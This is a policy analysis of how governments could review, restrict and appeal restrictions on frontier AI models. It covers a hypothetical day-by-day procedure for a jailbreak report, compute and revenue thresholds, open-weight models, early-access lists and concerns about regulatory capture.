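For most models, it seems better to give the agency at most one short extension and then allow release by default, even if its tests are unfinished, provided it can issue an emergency order if the results so far look alarming. The case for waiting until the tests are complete is much stronger for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them.

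#### Can the government find the staff?

Khan estimates that an early House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks that with this budget, CAISI would have less trouble getting computing power than hiring experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and giving them classified places to work. Many of those experts would come from the companies they had to judge, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

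*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Compliance was lower in systems with weak institutions, unclear requirements, poor checks or poor enforcement. The study was about protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage, but this finding applies at least as much to testing models.

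Fees from AI developers could pay for reviewers. Drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA staff since 1992, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. A similar fee would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, though critics of the FDA have long worried about a regulator that depends on the industry's money.

### A closed list of decisions

De Mooy would limit officials to five outcomes. They could let a release proceed, allow it with conditions, limit it to certain users, delay it for a fixed time to collect evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. Each decision would need written reasons based on published standards.

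A list like this makes officials consider milder measures before a shutdown. It would also have given OpenAI a clearer position in June, because a limited launch would have been a formal decision with reasons and an end date.

Anthropic's framework limits the grounds for action as well. In one version, the agency could act only if:

- the developer had failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation;
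- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. As another safeguard, the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

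These limits would make it hard for officials to punish a company they disliked. But they would also have left the government with almost no grounds for acting on 12 June, since Amazon was not Fable 5's official evaluator and, by Anthropic's account, pre-launch testers had found no universal jailbreak. If the NSA learned from a secret source that a hostile state was using a model to attack power stations, it might have to wait for an evaluator without access to that source to reach the same conclusion. The framework presents these limits as options that lawmakers can combine as they choose. A better version would let the agency rely on its own tests if it shows them to a court.

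Written reasons take time, but officials could use a single page to name the dangerous ability, summarise the evidence, explain why the existing safeguards are not enough and say what would end the restriction. In June, they would have had to choose between the jailbreak they described to reporters and the military-intelligence risk in Lutnick's letter, or explain how the two were connected.

### Time to fix the flaw

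De Mooy says a restriction should come with specified steps for getting it lifted. All three enforcement systems that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI security include corrective action plans, in which a company agrees to what it will fix and by when. A company that fails to do so can face penalties or a suspension.

Software companies have long had deadlines for fixing security flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. Anthropic, by its own account, had 90 minutes, and its fix took about two weeks.

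A reasonable rule might allow 14 days for a permanent fix for a serious jailbreak but require temporary measures within a day. The developer could block a broad class of requests, suspend suspicious accounts or limit some functions to users with verified identities. Attackers could still exploit gaps in these measures during the two weeks, and honest customers would have more requests refused. Testers should therefore check how many harmless requests a fix blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

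### Independent testers and a route to appeal

Someone other than the agency that wants a restriction should also check the evidence for it. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would publish its own view of the risk. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

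Khan doubts that enough qualified evaluators exist. She suggests that government staff could do the job sooner, since there are only about five frontier developers to test. The unsigned November framework would station federal examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who already knew a model could judge a jailbreak report within hours. But a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised, so an outside opinion would still be useful.

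A developer also needs somewhere to take a dispute. De Mooy proposes an appeal to another government authority. Anthropic prefers the courts, either through a fast appeal or by requiring the agency to file a lawsuit before it can restrict anything. Requiring a lawsuit puts the burden on the government, and the model normally stays on sale while the judge considers the case.

A lawsuit may be too slow when attackers are already at work, so an emergency order could stay in force during an appeal, with the judge or panel required to rule within about a week. A developer that won its appeal would still lose some sales, but it would not have to wait months for a ruling.

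Congress would have to create this right explicitly, because the export-control law exempts orders like Lutnick's from most ordinary review. An internal rule is a poor substitute, since the Pentagon ignored its own rule on who should assess the risk from Anthropic.

### An emergency power that expires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed an emergency power over AI systems in their AI Kill Switch Act. They wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down a covered system. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national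 intelligence, and would have to match the response to the severity of the incident.

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The article says the shutdown power applies when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", whereas the sponsors' announcement refers to systems that "can cause" it. Nobody has shown that Fable 5 caused a catastrophe, so only the sponsors' wording could have covered the June case.

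The sponsors' summary does not mention an expiry date or an appeal. Anthropic's framework would allow temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe and cancel them after a set period unless a court upheld them, but it does not specify the period. The period could follow the federal court rule on temporary restraining orders. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts 14 days at most, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same length of time.

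An expiry date forces the government to look again at its evidence before it extends a restriction. But a real danger may outlast the order, and an overworked agency could miss the date. An automatic reminder to the court and to Congress a few days before expiry would take almost no effort.

### What can stay secret?

Encryption export rules show how a procedure can be public while the government's methods stay secret. The export-control list covers most products that encrypt data with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, so a company can check its own product against a published number. For some products, the company must send a technical description to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the NSA. It can then usually begin exporting to many customers after 30 days, unless the bureau puts the request on hold. The NSA, which now judges AI models in secret, has taken part in this system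 for years without ever having to reveal how it breaks codes.

The comparison is limited because anyone can count the bits in a key, but measuring how well a model hacks takes expert testing. Published thresholds also become outdated. Almost every phone and web browser now uses keys longer than 56 bits, and the bureau has had to write broad exceptions for ordinary products. An AI threshold fixed at the level of Mythos Preview would soon have the same problem.

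The government could still publish a description such as "can take over a simulated company network without human help" while keeping the network's design, the test questions and any working exploits secret. Officials could also keep the exact passing score secret if they told each developer, in confidence, how close its model had come. De Mooy would let officials redact parts of their reasons to protect national security, as long as the redactions were narrow.

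De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, along with a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. The foreign-investment committee already publishes annual statistics about its cases without naming most of the companies. Under De Mooy's proposal, AI reviewers who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.

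Hospitals, universities and banks also need to know whether they can keep using a restricted model while they find a replacement. A notice could give existing customers a few more days of access to everything except the functions that caused the alarm. That would have helped the many users who lost Fable 5 overnight and had never asked it about software flaws.

Secrecy about early access is harder to defend. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August. The criteria for choosing them need not be secret, even if their names might occasionally be sensitive.

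### How the American proposals compare

The two companies that have published detailed plans disagree about the most important power, which is the power to block a release. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests. He would limit this power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that worsens those dangers, and he wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". OpenAI would let CAISI recommend changes but leave the decision to the developer, which would have to publish the findings and its response.

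Khan credits OpenAI's plan with avoiding a single government censor, but notes that publishing a warning does not prevent a catastrophe and a lawsuit afterwards does not undo one. Anthropic's plan is stronger on this point, although a company that accepts a ban in principle can still benefit if the conditions for imposing it are narrow.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. De Mooy describes the bill's main tools as transparency, independent audits and security testing.

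The same two members led the original FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other recent proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

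| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Independent evaluators or an agency | Yes, on listed grounds and possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI's framework | Company proposal | CAISI | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Independent auditors, with security testing | Main tools are disclosure and audits |
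| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised | Independent organisations | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill from July | No testing programme in the sponsors' summary | Yes, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff inside companies | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent organisations | Yes, and each covered model needs approval first |
| Unsigned November framework | Policy paper | Federal examiners inside companies | Does not say |

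Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest proposals. It would require models to meet government standards and let the commerce secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company increases its models' abilities. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator that can block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. A developer might therefore know that the regulator could block its model, but not what would lead it to do so.

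Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues worry that this is too long to leave dangerous models without full oversight. The delay could also leave developers subject to emergency orders before most of the standards exist. Congress could reduce that risk by making the expiry date, written reasons and right of appeal take effect on the same day as the emergency power.

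Khan sees a similar danger in laws that override the states. If Congress cancelled California's rules at once but CAISI needed years to develop its tests, neither the state nor the federal rules would work in the meantime. Political support for overriding state laws seems to have weakened. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with limits on state laws. By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws.

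None of this is close to becoming law. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has been in the House since 23 July (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was still setting out six general principles for a law (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

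### A jailbreak report, day by day

Suppose Congress has passed a law with all these elements, and a model has been on sale for a month. On Monday, day 0, a security firm finds a prompt that gets the model to write working exploits. It sends the details to the developer and to CAISI through an official channel. CAISI records the time and confirms that it has enough information to repeat the test, which starts the clock.

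On day 1, CAISI repeats the attack and tells the developer what it found. The developer blocks similar requests, even though this stops some legitimate work, and searches its logs for anyone else who has used the technique. An independent evaluator, chosen at random from an approved list, receives the same material.

On day 2, both teams try the technique on difficult targets that the security firm did not use, and they give the same targets to the best competing models. The public evidence about Fable 5 lacks this comparison. Its result determines what happens next in the procedure.

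If the competitors write the same exploits, CAISI closes the emergency case on day 3 with a one-page explanation. The developer has until day 17 to make a permanent repair, and the model stays on sale. The public learns about the case from the annual statistics, or sooner if the developer chooses to describe it.

If no other model can write the exploits and the temporary block fails, the agency issues an emergency order on day 3. The order suspends the model's coding functions for everyone except verified defenders and leaves its other functions available. If the developer cannot separate the coding functions from the others, the order covers the whole model. A public notice gives the reason for the order and its expiry date, day 17, while a confidential annex explains the technique to the developer.

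The developer replies in writing on day 5 and argues that the testers gave its model better tools than competing models had. A judge hears the appeal on day 8, with the order still in force, and reads the technical material in private. By day 10 the judge must uphold the order, narrow it or cancel it. Suppose the judge upholds it because the independent evaluator gave the models equal tools and got the same result.

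On day 12 the developer submits a new filter. Testers spend three days trying to get past it and run thousands of ordinary programming requests to see how many it wrongly refuses. If the filter holds, the agency lifts the order on day 15 and writes down why. If it fails, the agency can use the new results to ask the judge for an extension before day 17. If the agency does nothing, the order ends automatically. By day 30 the agency reports to Congress on the evidence, the order and the repair.

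This procedure takes about two days longer to reach a decision than the government did in June. An attacker might use the technique during that time, although the temporary block should make that harder. If officials had strong evidence that an attack was already under way, the law could let them act on day 0 and give their reasons within 48 hours. The order would still expire after 14 days, and the developer could still appeal.

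A case based on intelligence would be harder. Suppose the report comes from a spy who says a foreign military is using the model through a front company. CAISI cannot test that claim, and a filter will not settle it. The government could give the developer an unclassified summary, show the judge the rest, and ask the developer to close the suspected accounts before it restricted anyone else. If the government could not name the accounts without exposing its source, the judge would have to decide how many other customers should lose access to the model, based on evidence the developer could not fully answer.

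## Do the obligations fall on too few firms?

Putting the heaviest duties on a few large developers makes sense because the most dangerous abilities have so far appeared in their models first. But the American testing system leaves out open-weight models, the best of which are now only a few months behind the closed ones.

Critics of this concentration have three worries. Some think a handful of firms bear costs that every developer of a capable model should share. Others think those firms benefit, because they help write the rules and smaller rivals struggle to follow them. Anthropic's defenders suspect that officials singled out one company. That is a separate problem from how many firms a law covers, because officials could enforce even a law that covers every firm against only one of them.

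### Whom does each trigger catch?

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably passed this threshold, from 12 developers including Mistral in France, Huawei and ByteDance in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list ends in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it can argue against the classification.

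California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

Most of California's duties apply only if the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this leaves about five to eight companies. Brookings also wrote that no current model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used more than four times that many. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, the revenue test counts affiliates, potentially including major investors. A start-up with few sales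 could therefore be covered because of who owns it.

The threshold in President Trump's June order depends on a model's abilities instead of computing power, and the government keeps it secret. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the definition as "you know what I mean".

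| Trigger | Whom it probably catches | Who can escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10<sup>25</sup> operations | At least 12 developers worldwide, if they offer their models in the EU | Developers of small, efficient models |
| California: 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The developers of perhaps 30 models by early 2027 | The same, with much more room |
| California: 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Five to eight companies | A well-funded laboratory with few sales |
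| US order: classified ability threshold | Unpublished, but probably Anthropic and OpenAI at least | Open-weight and foreign developers |
| White House Accord: signature | Six companies | Anyone who does not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon |

The accord's signatories only loosely match the companies developing frontier models. One signatory, Nvidia, mainly makes chips, while Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model in December, did not sign.

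### How capable models stay under a compute threshold

A compute threshold works well if the most capable models are always the ones that took the most computing to train. That link weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by "thinking" for longer before it replies. This extra computing happens each time someone uses the model, so a training threshold does not count it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computing than its predecessor for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

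Developers can also start from an existing model. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists several ways, including distillation, to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just above California's threshold. A year later, better methods let a competitor reach the same ability with half as many operations, 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The competitor publishes the weights, and a third company spends 10<sup>24</sup> operations on fine-tuning that makes the model much better at writing exploits. California counts fine-tuning towards the total, but the total is only 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the most dangerous of the three models is well below the threshold.

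The counting rules are also open to dispute. Developers restart failed training runs, abandon experiments and use one model to write training data for the next. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if a rule counts only the final, successful run, developers can leave out substantial parts of this work. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz adds, in *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*, that several companies increasingly train one model in stages, so no single company bears the whole cost.

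A fixed threshold also covers too many models as computing gets cheaper. By 2030, many of the 200 models above California's threshold will be far behind the best ones. The EU's small evaluation unit could not examine that many models closely.

### Why start with the largest developers?

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first of a new class of models that find security flaws with unusual speed and precision, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A rule that covered only the three or four leading developers would have applied to it. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials can see who is attempting one and roughly predict what it will produce. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says this lets governments concentrate on a few big companies and avoid burdening the rest.

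Those companies can also afford to comply. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $20 million one. Applying the same duties to every developer would therefore add to the second worry, that regulation protects large firms from small ones.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, want the law to take this logic further. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they propose that a company's characteristics should trigger its duties, regardless of its models' properties. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

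Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because it keeps changing its models and has to keep watching for attacks on them. Regulators can approve each drug individually because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole firm in banking, since a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if it manages itself badly.

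Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A foreign spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would exceed a threshold alone, or combine a skilled AI agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

Regulating the company avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, and a law requiring a report after every change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that each covered company report regularly on any major new abilities it has found and how it looked for them. They also warn against making dangerous abilities the trigger for regulation, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

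A company might try to avoid the obligations by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

A harder objection is that spending is a poor measure of danger. A large company could spend $1 billion on mediocre models and be subject to every obligation, while an efficient laboratory with one excellent model would be subject to none. Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian policy report, that the special challenges come from the models and not their creators, who vary considerably. They preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, because training compute still correlates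 strongly with ability and is hard to disguise.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer to this, beyond investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. They maintain that the leading firms would still need their own rules because they would meet the newest dangers first.

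Each trigger seems to suit different duties. A company's size is a sensible basis for rules on guarding secrets, vetting staff and responding to jailbreak reports. It is a poor guide to whether a particular model needs testing before release, which was the more important question about Fable 5.

### How far behind are the models outside the system?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests and found that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days.

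Fable 5, which the government restricted in June, was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score. By early November, anyone with enough computing power could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on this index and which no export order can recall.

Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. The index measures general ability, and the gap in hacking could be larger or smaller. Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

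The direct evidence on hacking is mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the British simulated attack three months after Mythos Preview did, but succeeded less often and did badly at building exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

The American framework does not cover these models. It states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It also relies on cooperation, which Chinese developers have little reason to offer. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the latter being Alibaba's model family. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), in The Daily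 Signal, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

The exclusion of open-weight models changes little for Chinese ones. CAISI can download and test them without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone else can download them too. The exclusion matters more for American developers such as Amazon, which could give officials a model before publishing the weights. Testing at that point is more valuable than testing a closed model because it is the last chance to stop the release. The current rule also rewards the riskier choice, since a company can avoid review by giving its model away, though few would give up the sales.

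The EU's law applies to foreign developers that offer models there, and it does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk from the extra duties. The European Commission could fine Moonshot or order it to stop distributing a model in Europe, but it could not delete the copies already on people's computers.

Restrictions on closed models still have some value. If open models are three to ten months behind, keeping a dangerous ability off the market gives defenders roughly that long to repair their systems. They lose much of that time if the restriction also denies them access to the model.

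### Who gets early access?

De Mooy wrote in Tech Policy Press in August that the list of roughly 100 approved organisations may be the most consequential part of the American system. She argued that without published criteria, the list amounts to an industrial policy without accountability, in which researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups never have the standing to negotiate.

There are good reasons to keep the list short. A few companies maintain the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that almost everyone uses, so when Microsoft patches Windows, a village clinic benefits without needing access to the new model. Each additional organisation with access also makes a leak more likely, and officials already suspected that one of Anthropic's partners had ties to China.

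But hospitals and water companies also run old equipment and custom software that no large company will check for them. They often have few security staff, so they would gain a lot from a tool that does expert work. They cannot ask for access if they don't know what would qualify them.

Competing businesses have a different complaint, which is that early access gives the chosen partners a commercial advantage. Several of Anthropic's launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, build AI models themselves, and early access lets them study a rival's product. A security company on the list can also sell its customers protection that a smaller competitor cannot yet offer. If officials chose the partners, they would be handing out this advantage even if they had sound reasons for every choice.

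Independent researchers lose the chance to check what developers and officials claim. The public evidence about Mythos Preview came almost entirely from Anthropic, its partners and government testers, because few others could use the model. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign partners would be included.

### Did officials single out Anthropic?

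The Cato Institute based its argument about letters to other laboratories on the principle that the law should treat like cases alike.

The US government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale despite its universal jailbreak, a more serious kind of failure than the narrow one that Anthropic described in Fable 5. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report.

Yet the cases differed. GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, so officials could reasonably worry less about its safeguards. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, they also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. But this was a request made before the model went on sale, whereas the order took away a product people were already using.

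This difference could have several innocent explanations. Anthropic reached the new level of ability first. Its model was already public when another company reported a specific bypass, so officials could no longer ask for a slower launch. Officials also believed, rightly or wrongly, that Anthropic had refused to act, and they had doubts about some of its partners.

The suspicion that hostility played a part in the June restriction comes mostly from the earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Lin found that the president retaliated in that dispute, and the same president reportedly approved the June restriction. That makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, because officials who dislike a company can still have a real concern about its product.

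Later events somewhat support the innocent explanations. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model, about two months after the government lifted the controls, and does not seem to have received a second order. But Anthropic had by then promised closer cooperation, so the absence of a second order could equally mean that the first one had successfully pressured the company.

A court challenge claiming unequal treatment would probably fail. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a single person to bring such a claim, but only if the government had intentionally treated that person differently from others in a similar position with no rational basis. Being the first to sell a model with new hacking abilities would probably count as a rational basis. Internal records would be better evidence of whether enforcement was selective. If officials knew before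 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report, the charge of selective enforcement would be much stronger. If nobody had checked what GPT-5.5 could do, carelessness would explain the order at least as well as malice.

### Do the leading firms want rules that protect them?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favor. In June, after Amodei called for mandatory audits of models above a compute threshold, the analyst Holger Mueller said the proposal had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market". Mueller acknowledged that this was hard to prove, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026).

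Amodei's proposal would apply to Anthropic before almost anyone else, and it would exempt start-ups that train small models. The company most likely to suffer is a challenger that has just raised enough money to train its first frontier model. It would have to pay for the same audits as Anthropic, with less revenue and less experience dealing with officials. Investors in such challengers would benefit from a rule that exempts them, which fits Andreessen Horowitz's preference for a threshold based on revenue.

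The way the White House wrote its framework is better evidence of unequal influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which cites Politico. They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The request may be sensible, since developers run such comparisons all the time, but smaller companies had no chance to make requests of their own. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covers.

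Campus Technology noted that the largest developers already have the security teams and government contacts that a classified review requires. A smaller company might not learn that the framework applies to its model.

The exclusion of open models does not fit the theory that these three firms captured the framework. Firms that mainly build closed models would hardly have chosen to exempt their cheapest competitors from review. The leading firms seem to have had privileged influence over the framework without controlling it.

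### Ways to spread the duties

#### Tiers and capability tests

Lawmakers could combine the triggers. Any developer whose model exceeded a fairly low compute threshold would run a short, standard set of tests for dangerous abilities. Only models that scored high on those tests would face a full government evaluation. Duties to protect secrets and vet staff would apply to the developers that spend the most, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

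This arrangement also addresses the warning about developers who avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Computing power would trigger the tests, and the results would trigger the heavier duties, so a company could not avoid those duties by staying ignorant. The arrangement would still miss very efficient models below the computing threshold, but a power to test any model after a credible report of danger would catch some of them.

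Arnold and Bernardo suggest further ways to reduce the burden on companies. Smaller companies could report incidents without running the full evaluations. A model could also earn an exemption if months of use showed that it had not added to a particular risk. A regulator would have to decide on any such exemption for an open-weight model before release, because nobody can recall the model afterward.

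The definitions would need regular updates. Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to maintain a definition based on abilities. The EU already lets the Commission change its threshold, while California requires only an annual reassessment. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a useful division of labour in which Congress sets a broad definition and an agency fills in the details. The agency can then respond to new techniques without the power to regulate every chatbot.

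#### Shared testing facilities

A public testing service would reduce the advantage of large firms. California is planning CalCompute, a state-run computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and a report on its design is due by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. A small developer could use such a cluster to run the standard tests.

Evaluations require qualified people as well as computing power. Good testers are scarce, and a start-up may have nobody with the security clearance to discuss a classified result. CAISI could run the tests itself at no charge and give every developer the same explanation of its score. It would need more staff to do this; otherwise, small companies would wait longest.

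#### Open criteria for early access

Published criteria might grant early access to organisations that maintain widely used software, run an essential service or protect many smaller organisations. The last category could include a security centre that works for hundreds of hospitals, and giving the centre access would be safer than giving each hospital its own account. Officials could also reserve some places for independent researchers who agree not to publish the flaws they find until developers have fixed them.

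Applicants should get a decision by a set date, with reasons if the answer is no. Partners that build competing models could get access only to check their own software, with logs kept to detect any other use.

None of this would require Moonshot or Z.ai to submit a model before release. American officials can test their models' weights as soon as they are released and warn the organisations most at risk. In the months before an open model catches up, officials can also get early access for the defenders who are now excluded.
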